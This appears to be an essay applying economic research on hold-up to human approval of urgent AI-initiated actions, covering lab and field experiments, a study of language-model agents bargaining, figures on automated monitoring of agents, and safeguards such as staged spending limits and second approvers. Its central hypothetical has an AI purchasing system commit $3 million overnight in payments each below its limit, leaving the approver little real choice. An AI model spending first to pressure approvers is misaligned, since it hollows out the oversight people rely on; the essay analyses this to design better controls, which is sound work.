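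Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference between promises and threats by assuming that people care about keeping their word and dislike inequality. In one example, a seller has threatened to refuse anything below 80, and the buyer offers 60. If the seller accepts, the seller breaks even and the buyer earns 40, a gap of 40. If the seller refuses, the seller loses 60 and the buyer gets nothing, so the gap grows to 60. A seller who dislikes inequality therefore has a reason to back down. A buyer who has promised a fair split has two reasons to keep the promise, because breaking it would be dishonest and would make the split unequal.

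On this account, an informal promise from the inspector in the spring may help the trader more than the trader's own threat to let the fish rot, because a fair-minded trader is likely to give in when the inspector demands a concession.

The sessions with messages took place during seminars, and participants received a lower participation fee, so Ellingsen and Johannesson trust the comparison between the two kinds of message more than the comparison with no messages. *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) reports a companion experiment in which both sides made demands instead of the buyer making a proposal. Investment was again low without messages. Pairs that coordinated mostly reached fair outcomes, and sellers did at least as well when the buyer sent the message as when the sellers sent it themselves.

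Anger can protect an investor only if refusing hurts the other side. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009), in *Hold-up*, predicted that the threat of revenge would reduce hold-up only when the investor controls what the investment has produced, and their experiment supported this. For example, a portrait painter whose client offers a fifth of the agreed price can retaliate by keeping the painting. But in a version of the game in which a refusal would have left the buyer better off, about 90 percent of buyers chose the unkind division and no seller refused it, though 40 percent of sellers had still invested.

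The trader on the quay can withhold the fish, but the inspector would then lose only the hoped-for favour. An investor waiting for ratification has already delivered and may have nothing left to withhold.

Restraint also varies a lot between experiments. In another experiment, people invested less than half the time, and those who did gained nothing because their partners took the whole expected increase.

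### Pens with someone else's name on them

Students who play once for small sums may behave differently from people who trade for a living. Iyer and Schoar, in *Contracting when enforcement is weak*, sent 46 small-business owners to order pens from 107 wholesalers in Chennai, India, where traders have very little recourse to the courts. The owners made 494 visits and each time ordered about 600 pens, worth roughly 5 percent of a wholesaler's weekly revenue. About half of the orders were for plain pens, which the wholesaler could sell to anyone, and the rest were for pens printed with a company's logo, which nobody else would buy.

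The wholesalers protected themselves by asking for money in advance. The agreed advance payments averaged 36 percent of the price for printed pens and 12 percent for plain ones. The wholesalers charged no more for the riskier printed pens, apart from the cost of printing.

The advance gave only partial protection, since it covered about 40 percent of the production cost. Iyer and Schoar think it was mainly meant to deter customers who were unlikely to come back. Someone who expects to cancel doesn't want to pay a third of the price up front, and the wholesalers expected the remaining customers to honour the deal.

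Iyer and Schoar then had shoppers test that expectation on 75 more orders. On the day of delivery, the shopper phoned to say that the client had cancelled and that he could take the pens only at a discount. He asked for 30 percent off, then 20, 10 and 5. An hour later he called again to reinstate the order at the original price, so no wholesaler lost money.

Wholesalers conceded more often on printed pens than on plain ones, and in many cases accepted less than the pens had cost them. They gave smaller discounts when they had been paid more in advance. These results fit the theory, because a wholesaler has no other buyer for printed pens.

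But in 40 percent of cases the wholesalers refused to lower the price of printed pens or broke off the talks, which does not fit the hold-up prediction. The average printed order in this part of the study was priced at 4.84 rupees a pen, of which the wholesaler had received about 1.13 in advance. With a 30 percent discount, the wholesaler would still have collected about 2.26 more per pen. If the shopper had meant what he said, refusing would have left the wholesaler with only the advance and worthless pens.

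Iyer and Schoar suggest that the wholesalers wanted to avoid a reputation for giving in. A summary by the Indian research institute IFMR LEAD goes further and attributes the refusals to a rational calculation about goodwill rather than to social norms. That seems too confident. The students in Stockholm who rejected low offers were anonymous and played only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Some of the wholesalers may have been angry in the same way. This part of the study also included only 35 printed orders.

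Some wholesalers asked to speak to the client or to see proof of the cancellation. They evidently couldn't tell whether the cancellation was real or a bargaining tactic.

The experiment shows how people respond to a hold-up, but not how often customers attempt one, because the researchers told the shoppers what to ask for. The wholesalers had no such instructions, and none tried to change the price after agreeing to it.

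A related experiment is closer to an urgent approval, because the customer was the one in difficulty. Iyer and Schoar (2015), in *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, found that sellers in an Indian market turned down the order rather than charge more when a customer's misfortune gave the sellers extra bargaining power. They were significantly more likely to accept if the customer offered a higher price.

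Because of this restraint, some orders that both sides would have wanted at a higher price never happened. The same kind of loss occurs when an inspector would stay late for an extra payment but thinks it improper to ask. Iyer and Schoar also found that sellers were more willing to reopen the terms with customers from another state, who could do less damage to their reputation. Concern for reputation therefore explains part of the restraint that looks like fairness.

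### The same game between agents

Yao and colleagues gave Hoppe and Schmitz's game to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model acted as a company's sales agent or procurement agent and was told to maximize that company's profit. Half of the scenarios used the original game's numbers, in thousands of dollars. In the other half, the researchers tripled the costs, values and contract price.

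The 96 scenarios described different businesses. In one, a seller could adapt a seawater treatment unit to fit collars embedded in the walls of an aquarium's tanks. The agents played each scenario under Hoppe and Schmitz's four sets of terms and under a fifth, which had no contract but a prompt that mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price. With three pairings of models, this came to 1,440 games.

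Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, the quoted price or the renegotiable option. The renegotiable option, which had raised investment among people, therefore did not raise it among the agents. One Opus seller that had signed it expected the buyer to decline the option and offer about 0. "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt," it wrote. With the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign.

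The quoted price directly tested whether merely mentioning a number could influence the agents, and it had no effect on investment.

No seller adapted without a binding option, so the researchers asked buyer agents separately what they would do if the seller had adapted. Every buyer offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, or $66,000 with the tripled numbers. No buyer used the renegotiable option. In Stockholm, buyers had offered investors about half of the revenue on average.

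The seller agents also showed no sign of refusing low offers on principle. They accepted an offer in all 864 of those games, and nearly all the offers were 0 or 1 on the scenario's scale. But these sellers had spent nothing on adaptation, so the games don't show whether an agent would reject a low offer for work it had already done, such as an offer of 1 after spending 8.

### Textbook answer or calculation?

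Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents played selfishly because their instructions told them to maximize profit. They ran another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction, and no investment decision changed. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. Buyers still offered almost nothing for an adapted unit.

The change was small, however, because the prompts still described each agent as a company's sales or procurement agent, and one of the two wordings still expressed the results as profit. The test shows that the agents didn't need an explicit order to play this way, but not how they would play if told to treat the other side fairly.

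The models may also have remembered the answer, since hold-up is a famous problem. To test this, the researchers ran a set of 384 games that included controls and games with the numbers changed so that the usual answer was wrong. In one version, adapting costs 8, the unit is worth 14 unadapted and 42 adapted, and the option price is 10. The buyer will use the option even for an unadapted unit, so the seller gains nothing by adapting. None of the 48 sellers in games of this type adapted, although an agent following the rule "adapt if the option price exceeds the cost" would have done so.

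With those numbers, the seller in the same games could have given the buyer an extra 28 at a cost of 8, and no seller did. People sometimes make such gifts, as some sellers did under Hoppe and Schmitz's fixed price. But the agents were still instructed to maximize profit, so their choices are weak evidence about what they would do without that instruction.

In another version, the seller could win the sale by adapting but would lose money on it. For example, adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21. Only nine games reached this decision, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus never adapted. The researchers couldn't run a similar test on the renegotiable option, because the selfish answer there is not to invest, whatever the option price. It is therefore harder to rule out a remembered answer for the result that matters most here.

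To check whether the agents would invest when they could keep the gains, Yao and colleagues also made a buyer agent the investor and gave it a programmed seller. In one scenario, a film studio can install equipment at four levels before it negotiates:

| Level | Value to the studio | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 130 |
| 2 | 167.5 | 30 | 137.5 |
| 3 | 172.5 | 45 | 127.5 |

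If the studio's agent names the price, the program will accept as little as 0.5, so the agent should choose level 2. If the program names the price, it will take all but 0.5 of the value at any level, so the agent should install nothing. Opus and Sol chose the best level in all 768 of their decisions, investing only when they could set the price, as the theory of hold-up predicts for a selfish investor.

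Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much worse when they could set the price. Haiku gave up about 32 of a possible 137 on average, and Luna gave up about 89, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary. When the researchers told the models what the program would accept, the losses fell to about 5 and 37. At least some of the apparent generosity therefore came from wrong estimates of what the program would accept, so high payments from a weaker model to an investor are not necessarily evidence of a concern for fairness.

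Yao and colleagues cite other work in which models also came closer to theory than people do. In experiments by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), models acting as employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often relied on trust and bonuses. But when Liang and Xu (2026) had agents negotiate a supply contract with private information, the agents usually reached a deal, though they took longer than the theory predicts.

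### From these games to a human approver

The results for agents are very consistent, but they come from a narrow test. The paper is a preprint, and its main results come from two models. Sol took part in every game between agents, and Opus never played against itself. The 1,440 games are also variations on one problem, all with the same structure. They show that these two models solve it the same way every time, but they are much weaker evidence about other models or other problems.

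The comparison with people is also loose. Hoppe and Schmitz's participants were in a laboratory, with different instructions and their own money at stake. The agents received a short prompt with complete rules and exact payoffs, which left no uncertainty about the other side's incentives.

The prompt also said that the two companies would never meet again, so the agents had no future business to protect, a concern that probably influenced the wholesalers in Chennai. A selfish inspector will keep an informal promise if breaking it would cost enough in later fees, and a selfish agent could do the same. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that agents would hold each other up in a long relationship. The agents also couldn't send messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would keep a promise to another agent or believe another agent's promise.

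If people do hold back mainly out of fairness, and agents don't share that motive, companies that let agents deal with each other would have to replace contract terms that work only because people feel bound by them. A renegotiable option is one such term, and a promise to be reasonable is probably another. The replacements would have to make restraint profitable. In Hoppe and Schmitz's game, an option does this if the buyer cannot reopen the price, which is hard to guarantee, and if the option price is between 10 and 22. A price in that range covers the seller's cost of 8, and the buyer will pay it only for an adapted product.

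None of these experiments put a person on one side and an agent on the other, so they can't show how a person who must approve an agent's action would behave. That person may be as fair-minded as the students or the wholesalers, and so may not behave like the buyer agents. But people might not treat an agent the way they treated each other. They might feel less guilty about asking a program for a favour, or might think of the employee whose work would go to waste.

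A person's restraint may also depend partly on fear of being turned down. The buyers in Stockholm had reason to worry that an angry seller would reject a low offer and leave them with nothing. An approver who learned that an agent accepts any deal that leaves it slightly better off would not have that worry, and even a fairly decent approver might then ask for more. Yao and colleagues' games did not test whether agents would be so compliant after sinking real costs.

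The seller agents avoided hold-up by not investing, because they knew from the prompt that the buyer would set the price. An agent that knows only that a person must approve its work would probably prepare the action, and might learn of the extra condition only after the money was spent.

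## How approvers of urgent AI-initiated actions could extract concessions

The evidence on hold-up comes mostly from canneries, road checkpoints, power stations and laboratory games. None of these involved a person who had to approve an AI system's urgent work, so any account of what such an approver could extract is an inference from other settings. The inference is reasonable because hold-up depends on when the investor spends money and who must consent afterwards, and it matters little whether the investor is a person or a program.

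### Where people still approve AI work

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how their staff work with AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, and that two thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

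The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck inside the company. A long queue can give reviewers some power even without a formal veto, since they may be able to choose what to review first.

But most agent actions never wait for a person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how well AI developers oversee their agents, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the first figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system examined the agents' work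 afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Only about 50 a week reached people, after the agents had already acted.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which 11 percent of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Once it applies, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people can oversee high-risk AI systems and override or stop them, but it won't require them to approve every action.

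Human approval seems to matter most for a few large decisions, such as releasing a product, starting an expensive training run or committing a company to a contract. A company may have only one or two people qualified to make each of these decisions.

### From a quick commitment to a demand

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system to buy parts, and a supplier's factory burns down. Within an hour, the system has reserved the last free capacity at another factory, paid for new tooling and booked air freight. Each payment is below the system's spending limit, so none needed approval. But the company's compliance manager must approve any new supplier before the parts can ship.

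By morning the company has spent $3 million. The parts will be worth $5 million if they arrive this week, and less with each day the assembly line is stopped. If the manager refuses, the company can get back only $0.5 million by reselling the factory capacity. The manager checks the new supplier and finds nothing wrong, but offers to sign only if the purchasing department agrees to send all its future software orders through the compliance office.

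The AI system committed so much money overnight that the company lost its bargaining position. A human buyer would probably have needed several days to commit that much, and might have spoken to the manager before most of it was gone.

An AI system's approval request may strengthen the manager's bargaining position. The request might list what the company has spent, when the plane leaves and what the company will do if the manager refuses. The manager would then know almost exactly how much the company would give up for a signature. By contrast, an inspector who can't tell which traders are desperate has to demand less, because the others might refuse.

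If the two sides split the gain from consent equally, the size of the concession depends on when the manager decides. The table measures the concession by its cost to the company, in millions of dollars.

| When the manager decides | Gain from consent | Concession | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After a first payment of 0.5 that the company can't recover | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
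| After all the spending | 4.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

Before any spending, consent is worth the venture's profit, 5 − 3 = 2. After the first payment, the company must spend another 2.5 to obtain 5, so consent is worth 2.5. After all the spending, consent is worth 5 minus the salvage value of 0.5, or 4.5. The manager could charge 1 for consent even before any spending, so only the amount above 1 is due to hold-up. That amount is 0.25 after the first payment and 1.25 at the end. The total charge at the end is therefore 2.25, which exceeds the profit of 2, so the company loses money on the purchase.

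An equal split may understate what the manager can extract, since a salaried manager can probably wait longer than the company can. If the manager can also make the last offer before the plane leaves, the concession could approach 4.5. The parts lose value during the delay but a promise of more authority doesn't, so a manager who wants authority gives up little by waiting, as long as the parts are still worth having.

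### What an approver could ask for

An employee who openly asked for cash would take a large risk. Other concessions are easier to present as ordinary business, and the burden may fall on someone other than the company.

| Concession | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A larger budget for the compliance office | The company, or the department that loses the budget |
| Information | Access to another team's confidential forecasts | The people who supplied the information in confidence |
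| Favours | A contract for a friend's firm | The company and the friend's competitors |
| Authority | A new right to approve software orders | Everyone who later needs that approval |
| Changed instructions | A standing order that the AI system prefer certain suppliers | The company and the other suppliers, in every later purchase |

Inside an AI company, the concession might be computing power or staff. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the median answers as 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical and had nothing to do with urgent approvals, but the answers suggest that someone who controlled access to the agents could ask for a lot.

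Authority and changed instructions are the most worrying concessions because they outlast the emergency. A new approval right lets the manager make further demands. A changed instruction can also cost far more than the company would knowingly pay. If the new preference for certain suppliers adds $20,000 to each of the next 500 purchases, it costs $10 million, more than twice what the signature is worth. A person in charge of purchasing might work this out, but an AI system that counted only the cost to tonight's order would treat the change as a cheap way to get the order approved.

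Some requests for authority are proper, however. A manager who discovers that an AI system can spend $3 million overnight without a signature has good reason to want a lower limit. The company should probably agree to one, but it can do that next week, after it has judged the parts purchase on its merits. A manager who refuses to sign tonight without the new limit is extracting a concession, even if the limit is sensible, because the purchase already deserved approval.

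### Reasons to expect restraint

A salaried approver is easier to control than an outside supplier. The company can dismiss a manager who demands favours in exchange for approval, and a secure job is usually worth more to the manager than a single concession.

The threat of dismissal deters approvers only if the company can tell when they are demanding a concession. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are hard for people to correct. An approver who wants another day to check an agent's work therefore nearly always has a believable reason. The company also can't credibly threaten to dismiss the only person who understands the work, as General Motors found with the Fisher brothers.

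Demands can leave records, especially if the manager types them into the approval system. But the manager can instead phone the head of purchasing, or work slowly until somebody asks what would help.

The manager may also fear blame for the idle assembly line. This weakens the manager's bargaining position, because delay then hurts both sides, but how much depends on what the company punishes. If managers get into trouble for approving a bad supplier but never for taking too long, they can use delay to bargain at little risk.

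Some of what an AI company commits is also easy to use elsewhere. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent, but other models took up an amount equal to about 85 percent of the drop. An approver who threatens to delay a training run that hasn't started therefore puts much less than the full cost of the computing time at risk, because researchers can use the chips for other work. The figures don't show how much less valuable that other work was, and computing time that a run has already used can't be recovered.

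Finally, many people seem to hold back even when nobody can punish them, as many buyers did in laboratory games. For all these reasons, an employee is fairly unlikely to make a crude demand for money. It is easier to imagine an employee asking for influence in a way that sounds like good management.

### Platforms that change their terms

A company can't dismiss an approver it doesn't employ. Many AI agents depend on a platform that runs them, connects them to tools and customers, and sends them work. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models what happens when independent developers build agents for such a platform before it has settled its terms.

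A developer might spend months connecting a purchasing agent to suppliers' systems, testing it and building a record of completed tasks. The platform can then raise its fees, send the agent less work, restrict its data or favour an agent of its own. It can also change its certification requirements, which makes it an approver in the ordinary sense.

In the basic model, the platform leaves each developer only what they could earn elsewhere. If each unit of investment would earn r elsewhere, and the cost of adding another unit rises by c with each unit already built, the developer invests r/c. In Xie's numerical example, c is 4. A developer who can take only code and general skills has an r of 0.8 and invests 0.2. If the developer could also take the agent's full record to a competing platform, r would be 2.8 and investment would be 0.7.

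In this model, developers invest too little even if they have some bargaining power. They also have no reason to consider how their agents benefit other people's agents. For example, a payment agent may earn little but allow many purchasing agents to complete their orders.

Xie finds that the platform may choose to let developers take part of their records with them, even though it can then extract less from them. Developers invest more when they can leave, and the platform shares in the larger income. In the numerical example, the platform does best when it allows 42 percent of the possible portability. Investment is then 0.41, about twice what it would be with no portability. Xie describes these values as illustrative.

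The platform could also protect developers by promising not to change its fees or the way it assigns work. But a rigid promise might stop it from removing an agent that turned out to be unsafe. Letting developers leave with their records protects them without taking away the platform's right to refuse. An approval system could similarly let an investor take the record of completed checks to another approver, who wouldn't have to start again.

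Xie also models the limits of this idea. The other platform must accept the record, which may be out of date or apply to a different kind of task. Better verification makes acceptance more likely but also makes leaving more attractive, so the first platform may allow less portability. Each platform may wait for the other to pay for an exchange system first. Moving can also create security risks and duplicate work, and if these problems are serious, a platform may allow more portability than is good for society.

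Changing platforms also takes time, so the right to leave protects a developer who has invested over many months much better than a manufacturer whose parts must be on a plane tonight.

### When the approver is the one under pressure

Sunk spending can also lead an approver to consent to something that should be refused. Suppose the compliance manager is honest and learns that the new supplier may have faked its safety certificates. The manager estimates the expected harm to customers at $3 million and weighs a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of profit.

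If the company hasn't spent anything yet, the manager should refuse, because the purchase would bring in a profit of only 2, which is less than the harm. After the company has spent everything, consent is worth 4.5 to it, which is more than the harm. The same manager, using the same standard, would now sign even though the supplier is no safer than before.

Refusing would recover only $0.5 million of the $3 million, so consent is now the less costly choice, and the manager isn't making a mistake about sunk costs by giving it. But the company and its customers together are $1 million worse off than if the AI system had never started. An AI system that spends first, or a team that sets one up to do so, can get consent for actions that nobody would have authorized at the beginning.

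The gain from consent in the table is therefore both the most that a selfish approver could extract and the most expected harm that an honest approver would let through. After the first payment, an honest manager would refuse a purchase only if its expected harm were above 2.5. After all the spending, that threshold rises to 4.5. People who hate to see money wasted may let through even more harm.

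Claims of urgency add to the pressure. If the AI system reports that the plane leaves at six, the manager may not have time to find out whether there is another one at nine. A large number of requests can also leave approvers too little time to check. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents asked for one approval a day, and each approval took five minutes, the company would need more than 300 people working on approvals full-time. With fewer people, most requests would get only a glance.

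A company can discourage false urgency by checking afterwards whether the deadlines were real, and taking the fast route away from teams whose deadlines repeatedly turn out to be flexible. This doesn't help with the current request, but it gives people a reason to configure their AI systems to report deadlines accurately.

### Safeguards that keep the power to refuse

Spending in stages reduces both what an approver can extract and what an honest refusal wastes. If the AI system had to stop for consent after the first $0.5 million, the manager could extract $1.25 million instead of $2.25 million. An honest refusal at that point would waste $0.5 million, compared with $2.5 million if it came late. The limit has to apply to the system's total spending for one purpose, because the manufacturer's system stayed within its limit on every payment.

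The early consent must also cover the rest of the purchase unless something relevant changes. If the manager can veto the purchase for any reason until the parts ship, the company will still face the larger demand. A later check still makes sense if new facts emerge, such as a report that the certificates are fake.

Asking before spending anything protects the company even better, but there may not be time to wait for an answer. The company earns 0.75 if it makes the first payment while it waits. If delaying that payment would reduce the value of the parts from 5 to less than 4.5, the company's half of the profit would fall below 0.75, and it would do better to risk the first payment, as long as the manager is unlikely to refuse.

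Some spending can't be divided, so a company might instead tell its approvers to judge every request as if the company had spent nothing. The manager would then refuse the supplier with the doubtful certificates even after the $3 million had been spent. In that case the rule would give up 4.5 to avoid a harm of only 3, but teams would learn that spending first doesn't improve their chances of approval. The approval request could also leave out the amount already spent, as long as an auditor can see it, which would make it harder for a selfish manager to judge how much to demand.

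Criteria set beforehand limit what an approver can ask for. The company might require a replacement supplier to hold valid certificates, appear on no sanctions list and charge no more than 20 percent above the usual price. A manager who accepts that a supplier meets these criteria has little to bargain with. But emergencies tend to produce cases nobody foresaw, so the manager needs some freedom to refuse for other reasons. Requiring the manager to name the danger keeps that freedom and makes excuses harder to invent.

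A second approver can greatly reduce hold-up if either manager's consent is enough. If the second manager could decide within two hours, and the wait would cost the company $0.2 million, the first couldn't get more than about $0.2 million. But a second approver makes hold-up worse if both must sign. If each took half of what was at stake when the request arrived, the last to sign would get $2.25 million and the first about $1.1 million, and the company would lose almost $1.4 million on the purchase.

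The company also needs to prevent its staff from using the second approver to get around an honest refusal. It could let the second approver overrule an improper condition or an unexplained delay, but not a refusal in which the first manager identified a danger. Only someone more senior, who can see the first manager's findings, could overturn that kind of refusal.

Assigning approvers at random prevents teams from choosing a lenient one. It also makes it harder for an approver to plan a demand, because nobody knows in advance who will get the request. Random assignment requires several qualified approvers, which a small company may not have.

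Random assignment also makes recorded reasons more useful. Over several hundred requests, each approver should see a similar mix of good and bad ones. If one approver takes much longer than the others, and mostly when the company has already spent a lot, the company has grounds to ask why. A single delay reveals almost nothing, which is partly why the dispute over Fisher Body has lasted so long. AI systems could produce enough similar requests for such comparisons. The pattern wouldn't prove hold-up, since expensive actions may need more checking. Approvers who must explain every decision may also start to copy and paste their explanations.

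A ban on unrelated conditions would apply the courts' test for building permits inside a company. The manager could require new safety certificates, which address the reason for a possible refusal, but could not demand control over software orders. The AI system and the purchasing department should also be barred from offering anything unrelated in return for a signature. If the manager has a good idea about software orders, someone who isn't waiting for the parts can consider it later. The ban would not stop a manager from delaying without asking for anything, so the company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers.

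### When nobody answers in time

A company could treat silence as consent, so that the parts ship if the manager hasn't replied within an hour. The manager then gains nothing by ignoring the request, but the company may also lose the check that the manager's review provided. An approver who can handle 12 requests an hour and receives 30 will let 18 through unread. The busiest hours are probably when something has gone wrong, so the check would be weakest when the company most needed it. Anyone who wanted an action approved could also send the request while the approver was asleep.

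Treating silence as refusal is safer for the people whom a bad action might harm, but it gives the approver more bargaining power, because the manager can now destroy the value of the purchase by doing nothing. The time limit works like the ship's departure in the bargaining models. A manager who makes the last offer just before the hour is up could demand close to 4.5, twice the equal share. If the company refuses, the manager can let the time run out and claim to have been too busy that morning to respond.

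The company could avoid most of this by sending an unanswered request to another approver while keeping the action on hold. It would treat the request as refused only if no qualified approver replied before the final deadline. The first manager would then gain little by staying silent, and no request would go through unread. A final refusal would also cost less if it came early in the spending. Consent by silence might still be acceptable for small actions that the company can easily undo.

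The company would have to pay for this arrangement, because its AI systems run through the night and a second qualified person would have to be awake to answer them.
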